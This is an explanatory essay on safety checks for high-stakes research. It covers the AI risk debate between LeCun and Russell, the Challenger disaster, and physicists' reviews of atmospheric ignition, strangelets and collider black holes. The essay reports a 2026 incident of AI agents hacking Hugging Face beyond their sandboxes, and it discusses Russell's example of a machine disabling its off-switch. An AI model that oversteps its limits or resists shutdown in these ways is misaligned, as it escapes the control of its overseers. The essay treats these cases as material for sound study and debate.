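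A sceptic could use the same figures to argue against a slow check. At a 5% discount rate, delaying the whole benefit by one year would cost about $640 trillion. A review that runs alongside the research is cheap by comparison, but one that halts the research for years may not be, so it would be harder for it to meet the condition about cost.

### Price's argument and the *Challenger*

Price's rule that a worse failure must be less probable before anyone can safely ignore it gives any field a reason to check whether its goal is safe. He argues for the rule in words, but it can also be shown with algebra. Suppose a safety review costs *C*, the harm would cost *L*, and the probability of the harm is *p*. If the danger is real, the review has a chance *r* of finding it in time to prevent it. The review is worth its cost when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater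 than *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the review costs $8 million and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a real danger, and that we value each life at $1 million. If the accident would kill 8,000 people, the review is worthwhile when the accident's probability is above 1 in 100. If it would kill eight billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 100 million.

Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people should weigh the consequences of being wrong. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks a warning of catastrophe should be treated like a suspected heart attack, with the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss it. He asks whether those who dismiss the risk from AI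 have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the O-rings, elastic seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with forecasters expecting temperatures below freezing, he and four colleagues concluded that launching was too dangerous. They argued for hours, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay. NASA officials on a conference call were scornful. One said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Under this pressure the managers overruled their engineers, and the O-rings failed in the cold the next day.

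Price acknowledges that AI differs from the Challenger case. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system they expected to fail, whereas the scientists worried about AI are warning about machines that nobody has built yet. NASA also had procedures for hearing a warning, though these failed. Price saw no equivalent for AI in 2023 and concluded that scientific journals, national academies and others with influence had to take on some of the responsibility.

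Two further points favour the sceptics. Boisjoly could name a part, a cause and a temperature, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. Few warnings about superintelligence are that specific or have such an easy remedy. Price also chose a case whose outcome is well known. People remember the launch that engineers rightly opposed, and seldom hear about objections that proved unfounded. So the *Challenger* disaster shows how an organisation can mishandle a warning, but it isn't evidence of how often warnings are right.

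### Is it too early to check?

LeCun's best-known objection is that nobody can make a technology safe before it exists. At the Paris event he compared asking about AI safety to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist then, and they eventually became extremely reliable. He has used the comparison often, with varying dates. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a version set in 1920. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces a post that uses 1925, in which he also says that nobody yet has any idea how to build a machine more intelligent than a cat. According to Gizmodo, he likened regulating AI in 2023 to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

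LeCun expects AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, by gradual refinement, with some people hurt along the way. That is a fair description of how aviation improved. Engineers can't test a part that nobody has designed, and rules written early may suit the wrong machine. LeCun has a particular reason to expect this problem with AI. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). If he is right, tests designed for chatbots may reveal little about whatever system eventually achieves it.

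LeCun's turbojet comparison works well for smaller AI accidents, and it is a good argument for investigating each of them thoroughly. It doesn't work for an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Engineers could learn from turbojet crashes because a crash killed the people on board, and perhaps some on the ground, but left everyone else alive to investigate. The industry needed decades of crashes to reach Price's standard of about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

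His examples are also all technologies that turned out safe enough to keep, so they can't show that new technologies usually become safe. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), a French article that sets out the case for his view, adds nuclear power to the examples of cars and aircraft. But people also used asbestos and leaded petrol for decades before acting on the harm.

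LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a simple mathematical problem in which a machine's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has a small chance of switching the machine off, and the machine has a button that would disable the person. The best solution is for the machine to press the button, even though nobody has given it hatred or a survival instinct. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody would leave out the brakes.

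Later in the same discussion he accepted that there would be mistakes, as when early cars had no seat belts. His two car comparisons support different conclusions. Builders fitted brakes from the start because anyone could foresee that a car would need to stop, but seat belts became standard only after a great many people had died without them. If controlling a superintelligence is like fitting brakes, builders should work out how to do it first, as Russell wants, but if it is like fitting seat belts, they may not learn what is needed until it is too late.

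Russell pointed out that Facebook had once given a powerful system the wrong objective, to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that the company had changed the objective when the bad effects appeared. Both were right. The episode shows that builders do choose bad objectives and can correct them when they have time and the system doesn't interfere. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and was moderating, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1% meant human extinction, the expected loss would be eight million deaths. If Bengio was right, Russell and LeCun disagreed largely about how much risk is acceptable.

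Some safety questions don't depend on the details of a machine. The coffee problem, for example, applies to any system that pursues a fixed objective well enough. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose a robot calculates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless is worth +2 on average. If the owner can see the plan and switch the robot off if the plan is bad, the average rises to +6, because the bad cases count as zero. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting the owner switch it off.

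This is real safety research on a machine that does not exist, though it assumes that the owner recognises a bad plan and is far from a working design. Russell lists several unsolved problems, including that people often act against their own preferences.

It is also hard to know when "too early" ends. Russell told Fridman about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 called talk of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Within a few years the great powers were racing towards war, and Russell thinks this is why nobody could establish oversight of nuclear weapons while scientists were developing them. Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake in 1957 by expecting general-purpose AI far too soon. Experts have been wrong in both directions, so a confident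 statement that success is decades away is a weak reason to postpone a check that takes little effort.

Another version of the objection is that danger will arrive gradually. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Bruce Schneier repeats his 2018 view that AI and robotics grow out of earlier technologies, whose security risks are already here and increasing. That may be a reason to worry less about a sudden disaster, but it also means there are already risks to check. LeCun expects AI to reach the level of a rat, then a dog, and only later a human. A sceptic who believes this could say which stage should trigger a safety review, so that "too early" becomes a plan with a starting point and others can check whether it is followed.

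By 2026 there were some systems to examine. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing them. LeCun said he had "zero" concerns about such incidents, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. He argued that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the incident was totally preventable, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments that should have contained them. If he is right, the incident is good evidence that a check was possible and that someone should have done a better one, though it is poor evidence that AI is uncontrollable.

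### Useful tools, rival builders and interested parties

Russell's physicists are trying to make something that sounds deadly, whereas AI researchers are trying to make something useful. LeCun relied on this difference in the Facebook debate when he wrote that existential threats to humanity have to be designed as such. Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which was a by-product of fossil-fuel companies selling energy. Good intentions are a reason to expect that researchers will respond to bad news, but they don't show what would happen if the researchers succeeded. Even if Russell's physicists wanted to provide the world with cheap energy, people would still want them to check whether their goal was safe.

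Deciding whom to ask is harder. "The AI community" includes university researchers, rival companies and governments, and many of them are working on medical scans or translation, with no plan to build anything superhuman. The duty to check falls most clearly on those trying to build general-purpose AI and on their funders. But a careful answer from one company doesn't bind its competitors, and a company that stops may be overtaken. Russell is pessimistic about enforcement, comparing the problem to malicious software, which societies have largely failed to control. So the question has to go to governments as well, since only they can require everyone to answer.

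Anyone who checks their own work has an interest in the result. Researchers who find that their goal is dangerous may lose their funding and their life's work, and *Challenger* showed how a supplier can give way to an impatient customer. LeCun sees the opposite bias. TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy* reports that in May 2026 he advised people not to listen to chief executives, because they gain by stressing how powerful their products are. He has also accused those who warn of extinction of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which dominant firms shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Yet in the interview that De Agostini describes, he called their warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. It is hard to tell whether a warning helps or hurts the company that gives it, and LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is developing a different kind of AI.

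Such interests justify involving outsiders and publishing the reasoning, but not skipping the check. Outsiders alone would not be enough, because insiders know the most about the work. The physicists and biologists who reviewed their own dangerous projects had the same difficulty.

The last objection is that the test would never let anyone finish, because nobody can prove that a technology is perfectly safe and a determined critic can always ask for one more study. The NASA manager who asked about April was making this complaint, which would have been fair if engineers had opposed every launch. Price concedes that a rule about unlikely disasters could prohibit almost anything if people imagined a big enough disaster. He suggests relying on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and says the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

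The conditions also limit demands for safety checks, since few fields could do irreversible harm on a large scale, and the burden of each further check must stay small compared with what is at stake. It is also fair for researchers and critics to agree in advance on what would count as a satisfactory answer, because otherwise the researchers can't finish answering and the critics have no reason to stop asking.

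Constant questioning can itself do harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. This is a good reason to avoid exaggerating the risk, but a sound investigation that found little danger would reassure those students more than refusing to investigate.

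### Questions to ask of any field

1. What is the field trying to achieve, and who is working on it?
2. Do people who know the work, including its critics, think it could succeed?
3. If it did, what is the worst result that nobody could undo?
4. What could somebody find out beforehand, and at what cost?
5. Who has looked, and have outsiders been able to examine the reasoning?
6. What result would make the researchers stop or change course?

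If the answer to either of the first two questions is "nobody" or "no", there is little point in asking the rest. The last question is often the most revealing, because a check is only a formality if it could not change anyone's plans.

Researchers who are asked what would happen if they succeeded are being evasive if they reply that they will probably fail, especially if they are telling investors that success is near. "Nobody would be so stupid" is evasive unless the speaker can describe the sensible design. A promise to deal with safety later is evasive if the speaker won't say what "later" means. Listing the technology's benefits or attacking the questioner's motives also avoids the question. It is better to answer, "We don't know, and this is how we would find out."

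People who ask for a safety check can be evasive too. Some raise a new disaster as soon as someone has answered the last one, or treat every reassuring result as proof that the reviewers were biased. They are not really asking for a check if no finding would satisfy them.

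## How physicists checked whether an experiment could destroy the world

Physicists have had to answer a version of Russell's question at least three times: about nuclear explosions in the 1940s, a particle collider on Long Island in 1999 and a larger collider near Geneva in 2008. Each time they concluded that the work was safe. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that they checked well, because it would also have been very likely if they had taken a 1-in-1,000 risk of destroying it. How much anyone should have trusted their conclusions depends on their arguments.

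### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether an explosion could start these reactions and heat the nearby air until it reacted too, burning the whole atmosphere.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up an answer in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. A fire spreads only if the burning material releases energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, the gain would come from nitrogen reactions. The main loss would come from electrons, which would pick up some of the energy and radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it would escape without heating anything nearby. The three physicists compared the two rates in a *safety factor*:

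safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from reactions

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the fire always goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at these energies, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that fast nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for nitrogen. The safety factor stayed above 1, but it shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. That is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun, and no bomb then under consideration could have made enough air that hot. In a bigger fireball, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off more energy.

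The physicists arrived at the margin of 1.6 after exaggerating the gains, so it is less alarming than it would be as a best guess. The end of the report is less reassuring, and Alex Wellerstein, a historian who writes the blog Restricted Data, suspects that most people who know the story have never read that far. The physicists left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called more work "highly desirable".

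They wrote this thirteen months after the first nuclear test, which took place in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently produced an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has not seen it and cannot tell how closely its reasoning matched the later version. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive for making it look safer by comparison. At least one eyewitness to the first test was not fully reassured. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the flash go on for seconds and briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

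Later work supported the physicists. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it actually has.

The best-known figure, three in a million, has little to do with any of these calculations. It comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which she published in 1959. By her account, he had decided to stop if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than this, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports him saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. AI researchers have since borrowed his name for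 a proposed "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive a probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure at Los Alamos, about Compton's number through an intermediary. Bethe thought it was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton never corrected the interview, and Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk. That risk meant an expected loss of some 7,000 lives among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945, few of whom knew that anyone had considered the question.

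### Strange matter on Long Island

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a ring and smashes them together to recreate the state of matter just after the Big Bang. Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets* reports that worried readers flooded the magazine with letters after it described the project in March 1999. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered one of them in the July issue, dismissing the reader's fear of black holes but mentioning that the collisions might conceivably produce a *strangelet*.

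Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays quickly. But quarks of one kind cannot all occupy the same low-energy state, so a lump of matter might have less energy if it included all three kinds. Some physicists have speculated that this three-quark mixture, called strange matter, could be more stable than ordinary matter. A small piece of it is called a strangelet.

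A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would attract electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb an ordinary, positively charged nucleus. It might then capture electrons until it was negative again, attract another nucleus, and repeat the process. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe how this scenario would end, with the Earth reduced to a ball about 100 metres in radius. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the process could take many years, so a first year at RHIC without incident would not have ruled it out.

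John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They delivered their first version in September 1999, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, and later revised it under the same title as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. For a disaster, they found, four things would all have to be true:

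1. Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
2. Very small pieces last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
3. The most stable form has a negative charge.
4. A collision between heavy nuclei can make a piece.

They considered each of these unlikely, especially the last. A strangelet is cold and dense, and the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

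The physicists estimated the chance that RHIC would produce a dangerous strangelet. In experiments at lower energies, clumps became about 50 times rarer with each added proton or neutron, a factor of 0.02. They estimated that each strange quark would make a clump another 5 times rarer, a factor of 0.2. A dangerous strangelet might have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Clumps of two are common, so 18 more particles would have to stick, and the probability per collision is about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or 1 in 10⁴⁶. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the probability of producing a dangerous strangelet in that time is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

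That figure is only as reliable as the model behind it. Anyone who doubted the model needed evidence that depended on it less, so the physicists looked for some in space.

### What the Moon can show

Cosmic rays are fast particles, including heavy nuclei, that constantly strike everything in space. If their collisions have happened N times without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/N. A machine that makes n similar collisions then has a total risk of at most about n/N. The true risk could be far lower or zero.

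The Moon suits this argument because it has no atmosphere to shield it and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times. They assumed that only one strangelet in a million would survive the landing, which leaves 10²² useful trials. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²² gives an upper bound on the probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion.

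But RHIC uses gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and most of the collisions in that count had less energy than RHIC's. When the committee counted only impacts of gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energy, the count fell to 2 × 10¹¹, the same as the number of collisions at RHIC. That made the bound 1, so the natural collisions most like RHIC's ruled nothing out. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the stronger bound because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies, but that expectation again came from the theory.

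Dar and colleagues found a deeper problem with the Moon argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, any strangelet they produce flies onward at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop. At RHIC two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. If collisions made only strangelets that would be slow at RHIC, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

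Dar and colleagues therefore turned to the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in open space. Any slow strangelet this produced would drift with the surrounding gas and end up inside a newly forming star, which it would convert into strange matter. From a distance, this would look much like a supernova. If *p* is the chance of making a slow strangelet in one RHIC-like collision, they estimated that a typical star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A galaxy of 25 billion stars, each lasting around 10 billion years, would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and Dar and colleagues allowed strangelets to cause half of them. *p* must then be below 10⁻¹⁹, so the bound on the chance of making a slow strangelet in ten years of RHIC is 2 × 10⁻⁸.

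This evidence from exploding stars in other galaxies also avoids a problem with relying on the Moon's survival. The physicists expected a planet that turned rapidly into strange matter to end in a supernova-like explosion. If the Moon had exploded that way, there might be nobody here to notice, but explosions in other galaxies would leave us alive to observe them.

The argument has its own gap, which Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing. They concluded that observation alone could not provide an entirely satisfactory bound. They also insisted that evading the bounds requires contrived assumptions, which do not make a disaster more likely. Kent accepted the theoretical case for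 safety, and the flaws he listed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) did not affect it.

The committee made a similar argument about vacuum decay. Cosmic rays have produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us, which gave an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of vacuum decay for collisions between iron nuclei. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom later described applies fully to this argument, because nobody could have survived vacuum decay to record it.

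### A bound of 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent". Kent asked what it meant in lives. The world then had about six billion people, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120. Doing the same with the other bounds gives:

| Evidence | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
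| Distant stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 1 | No limit |

Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He considered a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone at least as bad, because the average death toll is the same and most people prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average.

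Kent accepted that an upper bound is not an estimate, and said that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But he argued that anyone who uses the bound *by itself* as reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. Multiplying the probability by the world's population is ordinary risk analysis, though Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova argument, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd". An American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark is also about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and hardly anyone minds it, but here six billion people would share the risk and would all die together.

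The first version of the committee's report contained worse mistakes. It described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although a risk at that level would mean 600,000 expected deaths. Kent later guessed that the committee had mistaken strong evidence against a near-certain disaster for strong evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have met only one, and its chance of escaping would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To reject a level of risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of strangelets would have to be about three, so at that standard the Moon's bounds in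 the table should be three times higher.

Dar and colleagues made a related slip when they said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk of destroying the Earth works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years. A machine could therefore satisfy the bound and still be nearly certain to destroy the Earth during that period.

After Kent complained, the committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. It still considered the theoretical arguments enough. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the original version of its report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

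Kent also asked how low the risk would have to be to match other safety rules. British policy on radioactive waste limited some risks to one in a million per year, for accidents that might kill about five people. Scaling that limit to six billion deaths gives roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². He conceded that the benefits of science might justify a higher risk, though they could not make that risk negligible. Probably no calculation could support a figure like 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in it would be much larger.

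### Black holes that might not evaporate

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was designed to collide protons at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts. In some theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short range. If one of these theories is correct, the LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes.

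Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to vanish at once. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate energy, and one this small should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) reviewed several independent arguments that such black holes evaporate and found them very strong. They then asked what would happen if all of these arguments were wrong and the black holes never evaporated.

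Cosmic rays are only partly reassuring about black holes, because the same problem of speed arises as with strangelets. Some cosmic rays strike the Earth with far more energy than the LHC can produce, so they must already have made any black hole that the LHC could make. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at almost the speed of light and could pass through the Earth in a twentieth of a second. Black holes made by two beams meeting head-on might be slower. Most would still exceed the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape the Earth's gravity, but a few might be trapped inside the planet and begin to swallow it.

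The difficulty would disappear if the black holes carried an electric charge, because charged particles lose energy as they pass through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes up to about half the LHC's maximum energy, and that the Sun would stop far heavier ones. The Sun has absorbed cosmic rays for billions of years and still shines, so charged black holes must be harmless.

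That left neutral black holes, which would interact with matter only through gravity and would typically hit about one particle while passing through the Earth. Even the Sun could not stop them. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would lose its charge without evaporating, but they could not strictly rule one out, so they looked for something denser than the Sun.

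A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with about the Sun's mass packed into a ball the size of the Earth. A neutron star has a similar mass in a ball roughly 20 kilometres across. Both can trap black holes that would fly straight through the Sun. A trapped black hole also grows faster in dense matter, as their basic equation shows:

dM/dt = π × ρ × v × r²

The left side is the rate at which the black hole gains mass, ρ is the density of the matter around it, v is its speed through that matter, and r is the distance within which it captures matter. If such black holes could consume the Earth before the Sun dies, those made by cosmic rays should have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago. Astronomers know of many such stars that are at least a billion years old.

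Giddings and Mangano made sure that the two halves of their argument covered every case. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from a strong short-range form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow to a dangerous size. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, dense stars would already have been destroyed. The two ranges overlap, so at least one half of the argument applies at any distance.

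They also chose assumptions that made safety harder to show. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as plausible in the Earth and as slowly as plausible in stars, and they allowed for magnetic fields that might keep cosmic rays from reaching a star's surface. They concluded that the black holes posed no significant risk. This argument is better than any of the bounds for RHIC because it closes the gap about slow products instead of relying on theory to show that the gap is unimportant. It still depends on the ages of stars, the behaviour of cosmic rays and a long calculation, any of which could be wrong.

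### Taking the collider to court

Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and a Spanish science writer were not persuaded. On 21 March 2008, before the paper appeared, they sued in Honolulu to stop the LHC. Asymptotia's *Law Vs Law* (2008) reports that they wanted a temporary order against operating the machine until CERN had produced a safety report and an environmental assessment. The defendants were CERN and three American bodies, including the Department of Energy, which had paid for part of the project. The legal blog Conflict of Laws adds that one plaintiff was mainly interested in the American defendants and did not know whether CERN would appear in court.

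Jaffe and colleagues had taken Wagner seriously enough to thank him, together with Kent, for correspondence about strangelets that decay, the gap in the supernova argument. They had also rejected his idea that positively charged strangelets would be dangerous too.

Opponents brought further cases in Switzerland, in Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights. Physics World found that none had led to a decision on whether the LHC was safe. The Swiss case failed because CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland make it immune from their courts. The judge in Hawaii ruled that American funding and participation did not give his court jurisdiction under the environmental law the plaintiffs had used.

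In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, a law professor then at the University of North Dakota, asked how a court should have handled a request for a preliminary injunction if it had reached the substance of the case. A preliminary injunction is an order to stop something while a case proceeds, and a judge usually decides whether to grant one by weighing the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side might suffer. This method doesn't work when the possible harm is the end of the world. If the judge treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero justifies an injunction, so anyone with a frightening story can halt an experiment. But a judge who first demands proof that disaster is likely would allow any risk to the planet below even odds.

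Disinterested expert witnesses are also hard to find, because the people who understand the physics are mostly particle physicists, whose careers depend on colliders. Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis on such injunctions, lists this shortage among the core obstacles.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson argued that courts can and must evaluate such risks, and suggested that they use qualitative reasoning where ordinary risk assessment fails. A judge who cannot follow a calculation in extra dimensions can still ask who chose the reviewers, whether outsiders have found errors, and whether the claims of safety have changed, all of which would have been awkward for Brookhaven to answer.

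Johnson also warned that how people frame a question about risk can protect an experiment from challenge. At Brookhaven, Marburger asked the committee to gather the arguments about safety, and the committee eventually declined to say how much risk was acceptable. Physicists could therefore answer everything they were asked without anyone deciding how much risk was acceptable, which was the question that concerned the public.

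One argument against letting judges intervene is that the physicists were very probably right about both colliders, so an injunction could have delayed valuable research for years because of a danger that did not exist. Courts could guard against this by requiring plaintiffs to make a strong case, which is better than having no court able to hear them.

### What made a check credible

Timing mattered in all three cases. *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (Physics World, 23 July 1999) quoted a Brookhaven press release that said there was "no chance" of disaster. Brookhaven's own committee reported two months later, when the machine was almost ready and a finding of danger would have been extremely unwelcome. The LHC paper came out in June 2008, about three months before the first beams. Kent wanted scientists to agree on an acceptable risk and do the research well before anyone had an experiment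 to defend. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) came closer to this by extending the black-hole analysis to a collider of 100 trillion electronvolts that was still only a proposal.

Independent reviewers were harder to find. The people who judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere were also designing the bombs. All four RHIC reviewers had research funding from the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory. Mangano worked at CERN, although Giddings did not. Even Kent thanked CERN for financial support. Still, the most important correction to the RHIC report came from someone outside the committee, who could make it only because the committee had published its reasoning and its bounds. The 1946 report was secret, so nobody outside the weapons programme could correct it at the time.

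A published number also lets critics test a reassurance and work out what it implies. Kent could calculate the 120 expected deaths from the bound of "less than 2 × 10⁻⁸", which he could not have done from a claim of "no chance". The LHC paper gives no overall probability, but readers can check its distances, densities and stellar ages.

In none of these cases could an independent authority have stopped the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was responsible for completing the bomb. The Department of Energy owned RHIC and was also the body best placed to halt it, and the courts had no authority over CERN. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote a letter objecting to an underwater nuclear test, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He feared that the public might turn against science altogether if it learned that scientists had gambled on flimsy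 arguments. His letter reached Groves but had no clear effect.

People can choose to have outside reviewers assess AI early, publish the findings and have the power to stop the work. But they can't arrange a natural experiment like the one cosmic rays provide for colliders. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, while astronomers have no comparable record of superintelligent machines. The evolution of human intelligence is only one case, and it happened under very different conditions. Today's AI systems have run billions of times, but that record is only indirect evidence about more powerful systems, just as the Moon's record of iron striking iron at lower energy is only indirect evidence about more powerful collisions.

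Physicists could also rely on well-tested laws where they lacked observations. There is no comparable theory of what a very capable AI system will do, though researchers may develop one. Without such a theory or a natural experiment, a published bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe would be largely a matter of judgement. AI developers can start with small experiments designed to test their understanding before running the full experiment, an option Kent thought Brookhaven should have considered.

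## How biologists checked, restricted or gave up dangerous goals

In at least three cases, the thing biologists were trying to make was itself dangerous: bacteria carrying genes from other organisms, a deadly influenza virus that spreads between mammals, and a living cell built from mirror-image molecules. These cases resemble AI more closely than particle colliders do, because people who worry about superintelligence worry about what will happen if its builders succeed. A collider disaster would have been an unwanted by-product, since the physicists at Brookhaven could learn what they wanted without making a strangelet.

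### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

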